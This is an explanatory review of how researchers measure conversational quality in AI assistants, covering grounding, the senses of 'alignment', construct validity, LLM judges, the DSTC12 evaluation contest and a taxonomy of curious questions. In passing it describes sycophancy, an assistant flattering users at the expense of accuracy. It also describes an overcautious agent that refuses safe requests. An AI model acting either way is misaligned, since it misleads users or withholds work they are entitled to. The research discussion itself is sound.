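# Measuring how well AI assistants converse: alignment, curiosity, richness, and the handling of ambiguity and correction

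## What makes a conversation good, and how a measure of it is tested

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language over several turns. Today it is usually a large language model (LLM) behind a chat window. Most tests of assistants score whether an answer is correct. A smaller body of research tries to score the conversation around the answer: whether the assistant asks when a request is unclear, checks that it has understood, builds on what the user says and corrects its errors. Together these are called dialogic behaviour, meaning what an assistant does to make a conversation a joint activity.

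An assistant can end with the correct answer and still converse badly, even in a very short exchange. Suppose a traveller in London tells an assistant that she is flying to Georgia next month and asks which plug adapter to pack. The assistant says she needs type A or B and adds some tips for Atlanta. She replies that she meant the country. The assistant congratulates her on a great catch, apologises twice and tells her to pack type C or F. That answer is correct, and a test that scores only the last answer would give it full marks. But the assistant had guessed which Georgia she meant without mentioning the ambiguity, and she had to find the error herself. If she had missed the word "Atlanta", she would have packed the wrong adapter.

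### Common ground and repair

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) provides a vocabulary for what went wrong. It starts from common ground, which is what both speakers take to be mutually understood. Its central claim is that a speaker has not asked a question until the listener has shown that they understood it. In one recorded example, a man called Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no.

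Every contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one speaker says something. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. The criterion depends on the purpose, and is looser for gossip than for phone numbers. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit makes a phone number useless.

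Evidence of understanding can be negative, like Barbara's "have a car?", or positive. People look for positive evidence rather than assuming that silence means they were understood. According to Clark and Brennan, its three most common forms are acknowledgements ("uh huh"), continued attention, and a next turn that fits the last one. People have to judge a text assistant mostly by whether its next turn fits, because it cannot nod and nearly always produces something that looks like an answer. In the Georgia exchange, the tips for Atlanta revealed the misunderstanding. If the assistant had answered only "type A or B", it would have been just as wrong, but the error would have been much harder to catch.

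A grounding act is a turn that builds or checks common ground, such as an acknowledgement or a clarifying question about which of several things the other speaker means. Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* compares a model made of such acts with the two-phase model that Clark and Brennan use. Grounding acts are appealing for measurement partly because researchers can count them in a transcript.

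Repair is the exchange by which speakers notice and fix a misunderstanding or an error. Speakers prefer to fix their own errors, and to start doing so unprompted. Clark and Brennan explain both preferences with the principle of least collaborative effort, which is that people try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. A repair that the listener has to start takes extra turns. How much effort an extra turn takes depends on the medium. Changing speakers takes a lot of effort in typed conversation, so people try to get more done within each turn.

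Asking a question is not always the best way to handle ambiguity. If a traveller asks which plug adapter she needs for Georgia, the assistant could ask which Georgia she means. It could also answer "type C or F for the country, A or B for the US state", which settles the matter without a question and adds one line for her to read. A measure that rewards questions as such would score the slower conversation higher. It should instead weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a misunderstanding, which is small for a plug adapter and large for a drug dose.

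### What "alignment" means

Papers on conversation use the word "alignment" for at least three different things, and some slide from one to another without notice.

In the psychology of dialogue, alignment means the convergence of two speakers in wording and understanding. The best-known account is Pickering and Garrod's interactive alignment account. Their *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue* (2004) proposes that the linguistic representations two speakers use come to match at many levels, by a largely automatic process. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) retells the classic example, a maze game from 1987 in which partners settled on a common scheme for describing locations. Speakers can align without agreeing, because people who argue or lie still have to understand each other, as Garrod and Pickering (2004) point out. Researchers now also look for alignment between people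 and machines. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) finds that hedges and apologies are associated with more turn-to-turn alignment when they come from a human and less when they come from an AI.

Elsewhere, "alignment" means that the assistant has grasped what this particular user wants. *LCAM* (2026), a framework for diagnosing failures in conversational AI, describes "semantic misalignment" as answering a different question from the one the user intended, or carrying forward an interpretation the user never endorsed. The Georgia exchange is a clear example, even though the wording converged, with both sides saying "Georgia" and "adapter" throughout.

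Finally, AI alignment is a system's fit with human intentions and interests. *Model vs. User* (2026) studies alignment in this sense by staging conversations in which a user presses an assistant toward one value at the expense of another, such as security over self-direction. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (2023) explicitly distinguishes AI alignment from "dialogue alignment" between speakers. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) uses the term more loosely. Its 32 types of "value misalignment" include switching between formal and informal language and referring to a link that isn't there, which most readers would consider faults of style and coherence.

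The distinction matters most for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic assistant may score high on two kinds of alignment, because it mirrors the user's wording and understands exactly what the user means, but low on the third, because it serves the user badly.

### What users judge

One way to decide what makes a conversation good is to look at what users report. *Assessing Interaction Quality in Human–AI Dialogue* (Marconi, Longo and Cabitza, 2026) reviews 125 peer-reviewed user studies of text, voice and LLM-based agents, published between 2017 and 2025, and sorts users' judgments into three layers. The pragmatic core covers usability, task effectiveness and conversational competence. The social and affective layer around it covers warmth, timing and the sense of dealing with somebody. The last layer,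 accountability and inclusion, covers transparency, accessibility and fairness.

When an agent failed to understand a request, users often still found it helpful if it admitted the failure and offered a way forward, such as a choice of reformulations. Agents that gave a probably wrong answer or repeated themselves got worse ratings. Short replies suited voice commands, but shorter conversations with LLM-based agents did not consistently improve perceived quality, so length is a poor measure of it. Users also sometimes reported a good experience when the task was unfinished, if the agent was supportive or apologetic, and a bad one when the task was technically done. This makes it hard to treat satisfaction as the measure of a conversation.

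Marconi and colleagues use the three layers to build a framework with four parts: Capacity, Alignment, Levers (design choices such as persona or voice) and Outcomes. They define Alignment as how consistent a system's behaviour is with user goals, expectations, constraints and ethical standards. This covers fit with both the user's wishes and human interests, but not convergence between speakers. They combine Capacity and Alignment in a two-by-two matrix, in which systems high on both are in the "sweet spot". Systems with high Capacity but low Alignment invite misplaced trust, as with a fluent symptom-checker that hides its uncertainty. People abandon systems with low Capacity but high Alignment, such as an agent so cautious that it refuses safe requests, and systems low on both never find users.

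The two axes are hard to separate in actual turns. Marconi and colleagues put repair under Capacity and the disclosure of uncertainty under Alignment, but a sentence like "I'm assuming you mean the US state" does both. They also acknowledge several limits. A single reviewer coded all the studies after an initial discussion of the categories, and there was no meta-analysis. Many of the studies rely on short-term self-reports, and nobody has yet validated the framework in an experiment or a field study. The framework works well as a map of what researchers have asked users about, but it cannot show which layer matters more, or by how much.

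### From a construct to a score

Curiosity, warmth and conversational competence are constructs, which are qualities that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. An operationalisation is the rule that turns a construct into a number. For example, a curiosity score could be the share of an assistant's questions that a rater labels as curious. If the rater labels 12 of 40 questions as curious, the score is 0.30.

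*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the full chain from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The claim is whatever someone concludes about the model's reasoning. Any link in the chain can fail. The curiosity score is already odd at the metric step, because it gives a perfect 1.0 to an assistant that asks one curious question in a hundred conversations and is otherwise silent.

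Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after. No single test establishes it, so researchers collect different kinds of evidence. The easiest to get is usually reliability, which is whether repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result. If two people label the same 40 questions and one finds 12 curious and the other 30, there is little point in testing the measure further.

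A measure needs that sort of agreement, but agreement doesn't show that it measures the right thing. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model, Qwen3.5, read 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI and score how much concern each expressed about safety, rights and explainability. The scores from five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99 (1 would mean identical scores). The same organisations had also filled in a survey on those three topics, and the model's scores correlated with their answers at only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights. The model may well have scored the texts correctly, since organisations can stress different concerns in public than in a survey, but its scores could not replace the survey answers. A curiosity rater could also be consistent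 and wrong if it labelled every "Would you like me to go on?" as curious.

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct. Assistants that score high on curiosity should also be the ones people describe as curious when asked separately. A measure has discriminant validity if it does not correlate too strongly with measures of different constructs. Suppose the curiosity score correlates at 0.5 with people's ratings of curiosity and at 0.8 with the length of the assistant's replies. The score has some convergent validity, but it mainly measures length. Kearns (2025) makes the same point about mathematics in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A model that does well on one mathematics benchmark should do well on another, but if its scores track geography trivia just as closely, they are not evidence of a specifically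 mathematical ability.

Criterion validity is how well a measure agrees with an outcome that matters outside the test. For curiosity, that outcome might be whether users learned more, or whether the assistant found out what it needed to know before giving advice. Even an established questionnaire can be a poor predictor of such outcomes. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, reports that standard closed-response questionnaires had no predictive validity, with a median correlation of 0.01. But the 95% interval ran from −0.47 to 0.61, so a useful link remains possible.

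Content validity is the extent to which the task covers all the important parts of the construct. For example, a score based only on an assistant's questions misses the curiosity the assistant shows when it takes up a user's passing remark. Ecological validity is the extent to which the test resembles the setting where people use the system.

Researchers rarely do all of this. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined 50 tasks in which social scientists used language models as measuring instruments. Convergent validity was by far the most common check, used in 38 tasks. Researchers reported no validation for eight tasks, and for 28 of the other 42 they assessed only one aspect of validity.

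### How benchmarks fare

The fullest evidence on AI benchmarks in general comes from Bean and colleagues. From 46,114 papers published at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, they used keywords, automatic screening and manual checks to select 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then coded the papers using the same list of questions.

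Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers usually cannot tell a real difference from noise. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

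To check the review's reliability, two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers. Their mean agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a difference of a few percentage points between categories should not carry much weight. The broad picture would hold even with a fair amount of miscoding. That picture is probably worse for conversation than for mathematics or code. Exact matching, which 81.3% of the benchmarks used at least in part, needs a single right answer, and a dialogue has no single right next turn.

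Kearns, in an Oxford master's thesis posted in February 2026, tries to put numbers on convergent and discriminant validity. The starting point is the latent factor model, a standard tool in psychology:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on all the tests, f is a shorter list of its unobserved capabilities, e is error, and L is a table of loadings showing how strongly each test depends on each capability. Convergent validity requires that two tests of the same capability both load on it, and discriminant validity that a test of something else load on it less.

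The data were scores for 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared. This factor rose with parameter count (R² = 0.47), and Kearns argues that it was largely a stand-in for model size, though it looked like general ability. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which model size explicitly affects capabilities and scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The analysis then produces three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

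Kearns claims more than the results support in presenting this as the first model to extract interpretable and generalisable capabilities from a large set of benchmark results. A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term split the variance almost identically, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have broken up the big factor. Adding size did improve the indices that weigh fit against complexity. The new model predicted scores on a held-out subtask with a lower average error than its main rival, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

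The worry behind the thesis, that a nuisance variable may drive many scores at once, also applies to conversation, even though multiple-choice puzzles do not. Reply length is an obvious candidate. If a curiosity score, a richness score and an engagement rating all rise with length, they will correlate with one another, and the correlation will look like convergent validity.

### LLM judges and user simulators

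Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that they prompt to rate or label conversations. The prompt contains the transcript, a definition of the quality being measured and a scale, and the model returns a number or a label in a fixed format. Qwen3.5 was essentially an LLM judge in the consultation study. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used an LLM judge for at least some of the scoring and 13.0% used human ratings.

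Researchers have to establish an AI judge's reliability and validity for each quality it rates. A particular danger is that the judge may share the habits of the models it assesses. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main criterion and judges' ratings as a secondary one. It also computed simple text measures that don't depend on a rater, such as reply length and counts of disclaimers.

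A judge needs conversations to read, and a user simulator can supply them. The simulator is a language model that plays the user, so researchers can test an assistant without recruiting people. *Model vs. User* builds its simulator in the usual way. It uses ten scenarios, five for each of two conflicts between values, and the user's opening message is written by hand. A second model, given the conflict and the context, then continues the conversation as the user.

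Simulated users are attractive because they give the experimenter control. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that an experiment on common ground must keep the information constant and vary only whether the two speakers share it, which is difficult to arrange with strangers but simple with a simulator. For example, the assistant could have the traveller's itinerary, which includes Tbilisi, in every run. In half of the runs the simulated traveller would mention the itinerary, and in the other half she wouldn't know that the assistant has it. If the assistant explains which Georgia it means only when she doesn't know, it is keeping track of what the two of them share. Only a comparison with real people can show whether a real traveller would behave like the simulated one.

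## Rating whole conversations on ten qualities: the 2025 DSTC12 challenge

Researchers can find out whether a bot seemed curious or trustworthy by asking the person who just talked to it, but they would like a program that can predict such ratings from the transcript. In 2025 the Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a series of research competitions, held a contest to build one. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* that the winning program's scores had an average correlation of only 0.168 with people's ratings, counting negative correlations as positive.

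### How the contest worked

For the test set, undergraduates talked to six bots in the last quarter of 2024: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Mistral Nemo, Llama 3 70B and Cohere's Command R+. The organisers randomly assigned each student a bot and one of six topics, which ranged from finding an apartment to something silly. After about 15 turns, the student rated the conversation for empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality. The choice of qualities followed *Back to Principles* (Zhang, Sedoc and Levina, 2024), which presents a questionnaire designed by matching existing rating scales to measures from linguistic theory.

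Entrants received 185 rated development conversations, which the organisers had collected in 2023 and early 2024 with a partly different set of bots. The entrants built automatic scorers and ran them on the 120 test conversations. The rules allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the contest did not test the strongest judges of its time. As a baseline, the organisers prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to score all ten qualities from 1 to 5 in a single reply. Only two teams entered. Team 1 submitted four systems, and Team 2 prompted Qwen2.5-7B.

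The organisers compared each scorer with the students using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the conversations. Each source ranks the conversations from lowest to highest, and d is the difference between a conversation's two ranks. If there are no ties among n conversations, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose students' ratings rank five conversations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for curiosity and a scorer ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect match gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. Tied conversations, common on a five-point scale, each get the average of their ranks. Scoring every conversation two points too high does not lower ρ, because the order stays the same.

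Six students produced the whole test set, about 20 conversations each, and each conversation had only one rater, so there is no way to check the ratings' reliability. Differences between conversations are also mixed up with differences between students. If one student gives almost every bot a 9 for curiosity and another rarely goes above 4, the ranking of the 120 conversations depends heavily on who rated them, and a scorer that sees only the transcript has little chance of reproducing it. Mendonça and colleagues do not report any correction for this, but they say they want a more diverse group of participants in future.

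Team 1's paper, *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues), describes further problems with the development data. Only 54 of the 185 conversations had all ten ratings. The curiosity scale ran from 0 to 100 in the development data, although most ratings fell between 6 and 10, and from 1 to 10 in the test set. The team also understood from the organisers that the raters included paid online workers and lab members. If some of these raters had only read the conversations they rated, they could not easily judge how much a bot had tried to get to know them.

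### What the scorers achieved

The table gives the correlation between each scorer's ratings and the students' ratings. The last two rows average each column, first ignoring the minus signs (the official score) and then including them.

| Quality | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.065 | −0.079 | −0.118 |
| Trust | −0.112 | 0.007 | 0.241 |
| Skill | −0.096 | −0.225 | −0.109 |
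| Talent | 0.096 | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| Capability | 0.068 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| Relevance | 0.234 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Non-repetition | 0.385 | 0.107 | 0.222 |
| Proactivity | −0.025 | −0.146 | 0.019 |
| Curiosity | 0.225 | 0.369 | 0.006 |
| Overall | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.312 |
| Mean, signs ignored | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| Mean, signs kept | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

The baseline beat both teams, mostly because it did better on relevance and non-repetition. With 120 conversations, a correlation must be above about 0.18 or below about -0.18 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Mendonça and colleagues write that most of the correlations were significant, but only ten of the thirty are that large, and one of those is negative. All three scorers did fairly well on overall quality but were much less dependable on the specific qualities.

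Team 1's prompted language model had the best test result for curiosity, 0.369, but it had scored −0.02 on the validation data that Elizabeth and colleagues set aside from the development set. Their regression model, a smaller network trained on the ratings, fell from 0.68 on the validation data to 0.09 on the test. Choosing between the two systems by their validation scores would therefore have meant picking the worse one. The validation set had only about 60 conversations with curiosity ratings, and the regression model had probably learned quirks of the development data.

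Mendonça and colleagues also report that all the automatic scorers rated Mistral higher relative to the other bots than the students did, which they call strange. They suspect that this mismatch caused much of the drop between development and test results, but they do not explain why the scorers rated Mistral so highly. The fault is serious because people want such scorers mainly to compare bots. A developer relying on these scorers, even several of them, would have overrated Mistral.

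*Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much higher best average for the previous round, in 2023: 0.534 for whole English conversations. But the scorers had only four broad qualities to predict (coherence, likeability, informativeness and overall quality), and the winning team could use ChatGPT. The test sets were also small, with 99 conversations in English and three in Spanish. On the Spanish set, the winner and the baseline both scored 0.808. According to a footnote, agreement between the online workers who supplied the human ratings was near random until the organisers restricted the job to a selected pool.

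Newer and larger judges have not clearly solved the problem. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, tested four models on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers. The best correlation with the participants' own view of how well the conversation went was 0.32 from audio and 0.28 from a transcript. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 reached correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with human judgments of intentionality and style. By contrast, *MultiTalk* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.84 between Gemma-4-31B and human raters, on 100 samples from five speech systems. Some of this gap may come from how much the conversations differ in quality. The best judge that Züfle and colleagues tested could tell a very successful conversation from a very unsuccessful one about 94% of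 the time, but no judge reached 70% on more ordinary pairs.

### Two definitions of curiosity

The students rated curiosity by answering the question "How much did the chatbot try to get to know you?" The baseline judge's prompt instead defined curiosity as showing engagement by "exploring the topic further or encouraging deeper discussion".

The two definitions can easily lead to different scores for the same conversation. Suppose a student asks about black holes, and the bot explains event horizons and offers to go on to Hawking radiation. The judge should score it as curious because it explored the topic, but the student could fairly give it the lowest mark because it learned nothing about her. If another bot asked what made her wonder about black holes and whether she is studying physics, she would probably rate it highly, while the judge might treat the questions as a detour.

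The baseline's 0.225 is therefore the correlation between students' ratings of one quality and Llama's ratings of another. That is poor for a curiosity scorer, but perhaps reasonable for two qualities that only partly overlap. A bot that asks more questions of any kind may well score higher on both, which could be enough to produce the correlation.

The students and the judge also used different definitions of proactivity. Students rated whether the replies moved the conversation along different topics, while the judge rated whether the bot anticipated the user's needs. The correlation between their ratings was −0.025. For skill and talent, students were asked only whether their partner seemed skilled or talented. The judge's prompt defined both as providing accurate and relevant information, with "competence" in one definition and "talent" in the other. The correlations still had opposite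 signs, −0.096 for skill and +0.096 for talent, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

Team 1 did not have the raters' instructions either. Elizabeth and colleagues write that the instructions would have helped the team define the qualities in its prompts. So the low correlations partly reflect how well each entrant guessed how the students understood the qualities. Giving the judge the same questions as the students would have tested more fairly whether a model can predict their answers.

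### How the averaging rule affects the ranking

The official score averages the absolute values of the correlations, so a negative correlation raises it as much as a positive one of the same size. Team 1's correlation for skill was −0.225, so its scorer tended to give higher skill scores to conversations that students rated lower. This added 0.0225 to the team's official average, whereas keeping the minus sign would have subtracted 0.0225. Team 1's three negative correlations, for empathy, skill and proactivity, made up about 30% of its official score.

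If the signs are kept, the averages are 0.122 for the baseline, 0.090 for Team 2 and 0.060 for Team 1, so the two teams swap places. Ignoring the signs also affected which of Team 1's systems counted. The official figures are for its prompted language model, which had a slightly higher average without signs than its regression model. But the regression model, which Team 1 had also submitted, had only one negative correlation and a signed average of about 0.126, so it could have tied with the baseline for first place on a signed average.

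Ignoring signs also gives useless scorers a score above zero. If a program assigned random numbers to 120 conversations, its correlations would fall on both sides of zero, with an average size of about 0.07. That would be its official score, more than 40% of the winner's.

Mendonça and colleagues suggest that some correlations were negative because, without consistent definitions, some participants may have reverse-coded certain dimensions, using high numbers for low amounts. This is plausible for non-repetition, because the students were asked "How repetitive was this chatbot?" and a scorer built around that wording could easily give repetitive chatbots high scores. It is much less plausible for skill or empathy, where few people would take a high score to mean less of the quality. The baseline's published prompt doesn't reverse skill or trust, but both correlations were negative. Elizabeth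 and colleagues had also tuned their systems for positive correlations. If the organisers were worried about reversed scales, they could have asked each entrant to declare the direction before the test.

### Whether the qualities are separable

The ten ratings may measure far fewer than ten separate qualities. A student who enjoyed a conversation may give it high marks for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Anyone would also find it hard to distinguish "skilled", "talented" and "capable". Mendonça and colleagues do not report how the students' ratings of the ten qualities correlated with one another, so it is unclear how many separate qualities the students were judging.

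In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, Chen, Babkin and colleagues (2025) took five models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and trained them further on three sets of conversations. The models had between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Three automatic evaluators scored their replies before and after this training. GPT-4 rated turn-taking, recognition of the user's intention, coherence between parts of the dialogue and tracking of what words refer to. Themis rated context maintenance, interestingness, use of knowledge and naturalness. UniEval scored qualities including naturalness, coherence and understandability.

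GPT-4's four scores correlated with one another at between 0.90 and 0.99, and Themis's four at between 0.83 and 0.93. Correlations between the two evaluators' scores were only moderate. The clearest example is naturalness, which both UniEval and Themis scored. Their naturalness scores correlated at 0.49, while UniEval's scores for naturalness and understandability correlated at 0.99. The scores therefore depended more on the evaluator than on the quality being measured, which means they fail on discriminant validity. Their convergent validity is also unimpressive.

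Chen and colleagues suggest a more benign explanation: all aspects of dialogue may have improved together during training. Their sample runs from tiny untrained models, whose replies were often repetitive, to much better trained ones. A barely readable reply deserves low marks for everything, so even a perfect judge would produce high correlations. This could account for much of the pattern within each evaluator, but it doesn't explain why two evaluators' scores for naturalness agree so much less than one evaluator's scores for two different qualities. They also note that GPT-4 gave all four scores in answer to one prompt, which may have encouraged it to blur them. The DSTC12 baseline also gave all ten of its scores in answer to one prompt.

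Two simple features of the text, the variety of words in a reply and how much of its wording it shared with the prompt, together explained 51% of the variance in GPT-4's turn-taking score and 22% in its score for recognising intentions. Variety and overlap may be part of good turn-taking, but a model can easily improve on these measures without becoming better at conversation.

Human raters also have trouble scoring qualities separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of twelve models that scored essays, compared judges with human raters on two sets of essays using the same scoring scheme. No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. The audit also warns that correlations between raw scores are not by themselves evidence of a halo, since people who are good at one part of writing are often good at others.

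Some newer judges separate qualities better than untrained people do. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The average agreement between criteria was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, close to the value for experts. For online crowd workers, it was between 0.36 and 0.57 for every pair of criteria. Rating a summary is easier than rating a 15-turn conversation, but the result suggests that LLM judges don't inevitably produce high correlations. It also suggests that the students' ratings, which served as the standard in DSTC12, may have separated the qualities less clearly than the LLM judges' ratings did.

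### Labelling behaviour turn by turn

Deciding whether a reply contradicts an earlier one is easier than rating a whole conversation's consistency out of five. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces ABC-Eval, a method based on this idea. An annotator marks whether each of the bot's turns shows specific behaviours, such as ignoring what the user just said, repeating earlier information or reacting appropriately to an emotion. The method had 16 such labels at first, and the score for each is the share of the bot's turns that show the behaviour.

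To compare this with ratings, Finch and colleagues collected 400 conversations, averaging about 30 turns, between 46 undergraduates and four chatbots chosen in October 2021. Paid annotators who had not taken part in the conversations applied the behaviour labels, rated each turn and each whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and chose the better of two conversations on each quality. A second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations to measure agreement.

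Annotators agreed more on most of the behaviour labels than on most of the ratings or choices. Training may explain some of this agreement, since annotators had to work through three practice conversations and see their mistakes before they could start labelling. The labels were also generally better at predicting how the students had rated their own conversations. Common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors, while the use of factual knowledge was a poor one.

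Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six possible pairs of bots each measure could tell apart at the 5% significance level. The self-contradiction label separated five pairs, but whole-conversation ratings of consistency separated only two. Relevance was an exception, because turn-by-turn ratings separated three pairs and the labels for irrelevant replies and for ignoring the user separated two each. When the researchers combined measures to predict quality, many of the labels added information that the others lacked. The whole-conversation ratings overlapped more, so ten such ratings may not give ten separate results.

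The main drawback is the time labelling takes. The final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 19.9 for turn-by-turn ratings and 2.8 for rating the whole conversation. Finch and colleagues recommend whole-conversation ratings for overall quality and behaviour labels for a bot's specific strengths and weaknesses. That advice fits the DSTC12 results, where overall quality was the only item that all three scorers predicted with any success.

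A list of labels can also go out of date. The 2021 chatbots violated common sense in about 15–20% of their replies, so there were many violations to count. They were almost never offensive, and the label for antisocial replies could not distinguish any two bots. Labels designed around the mistakes of 2021 could become just as uninformative for assistants that rarely make those mistakes.

The label closest to curiosity is "follow-up", which covers a reply that explores, elaborates on or asks about the ideas in the previous turn. It distinguished the bots in five of the six pairs, but it would not have resolved the confusion in DSTC12, because a bot that explains more about black holes and a bot that asks the student why she is interested in them would both get the label. Telling them apart requires a taxonomy of questions, and researchers have since applied one to real chat logs.

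## Counting curious questions in real chat logs

Researchers have often measured curiosity in language models by the questions a model produces, as in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah and Mihalcea, 2025). But an assistant may ask a question only to find out which format the user wants, or to offer to continue. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted about 235,000 questions from recorded conversations into kinds and counted only some kinds as curious. They also looked at how users replied to curious questions and surveyed people on whether they wanted assistants to ask them.

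### What psychologists mean by curiosity

Psychologists have not agreed on a definition of curiosity, as Kidd and Hayden (2015) explain in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*. Daniel Berlyne, a leading curiosity researcher of the twentieth century, distinguished perceptual curiosity, which draws people and animals to new sights and sounds, from epistemic curiosity, the desire for knowledge. He also separated the desire for a particular piece of information from the general desire for stimulation that a bored person feels.

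Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge. People have to know something about a subject to notice what they are missing. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* explains that curiosity should therefore be strongest when the gap is moderate and vanish once the gap closes. Kidd and Hayden describe a trivia experiment that fits this account. People were most curious about answers they half knew, and were willing to pay for them even though they could have had them free after the session.

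On a common view, curiosity also means wanting information for its own sake, so someone who wants it for an immediate practical purpose is not strictly curious. If an assistant asks which Georgia a traveller means so that it can recommend a plug adapter, its question would not count as curious. But an observer often cannot tell why someone wants information. Kidd and Hayden settle for a looser definition, "a drive state for information". *Curiosity Is Contagious* uses the same definition and identifies curiosity from what learners report about themselves and what they do afterwards.

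Chat logs contain no self-reports of curiosity, so researchers have to rely on behaviour, and questions are the obvious behaviour to count. Education researchers also treat students' questions as a marker of curiosity. The review *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) describes encouraging results from language models that score the quality of those questions.

### Twelve kinds of question

Borah and colleagues distinguish six kinds of curious question, of which four are ordinary and two are problematic. The table applies their taxonomy to a student who wants help with an essay arguing that schools should start later.

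| Group | Kind | What the question does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Information-gap | Asks about missing knowledge that would deepen understanding | "What evidence would change your view?" |
| Curious | Causal-explanatory | Asks why or how something happens | "Why do you think teenagers fall asleep so late?" |
| Curious | Exploratory broadening | Invites alternatives or implications | "What other arguments might be worth considering?" |
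| Curious | Reflective-metacognitive | Asks users to examine their own reasoning | "What are you assuming about how students would use the extra hour?" |
| Curious | Perspective-taking | Brings in another person's viewpoint | "How might a parent who leaves for work at seven see this?" |
| Curious | Counterfactual-hypothetical | Changes a condition and asks what follows | "What if students just went to bed an hour later?" |
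| Ordinary | Context request | Asks for information the task needs | "Which country is the essay about?" |
| Ordinary | Clarification repair | Resolves an ambiguity | "Do you mean later in the day or at an older age?" |
| Ordinary | Task management | Settles format, length or tone | "Do you want an outline or a full draft?" |
| Ordinary | Engagement maintenance | Keeps the conversation going | "Would you like me to continue?" |
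| Problematic | Privacy probing | Seeks sensitive personal details | "Do you take any medication for your sleep?" |
| Problematic | Leading or steering | Pushes the user toward an answer | "Isn't it obvious that later is better?" |

The curious kinds of question draw partly on research into tutoring, and most are questions a good tutor would ask. This makes the taxonomy's definition of curiosity unusual, because it mainly picks out questions that are likely to make the user think. In Loewenstein's account, a curious person lacks knowledge, but a tutor who asks what a student is assuming may already know the answer. The taxonomy also classes "Which country is the essay about?" as ordinary, even though the answer would fill a gap in what the assistant knows.

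Other measures reward nearly the opposite. For the curiosity item in DSTC12, students were asked how much the bot had tried to get to know them. In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chat for ten rounds with a stranger played by Grok-3, and used how often the models asked questions as a measure of social curiosity. Their example of a curious reply asks how the stranger's day was, which would probably count as engagement maintenance under the taxonomy.

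### Labelling the questions

The conversations come from four public datasets. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT contain people's conversations with language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and small open models such as Vicuna, mostly released in 2023. In OASST1, people wrote both sides of the conversation, so Borah and colleagues treat it as a comparison that shows how people behave when they play an assistant.

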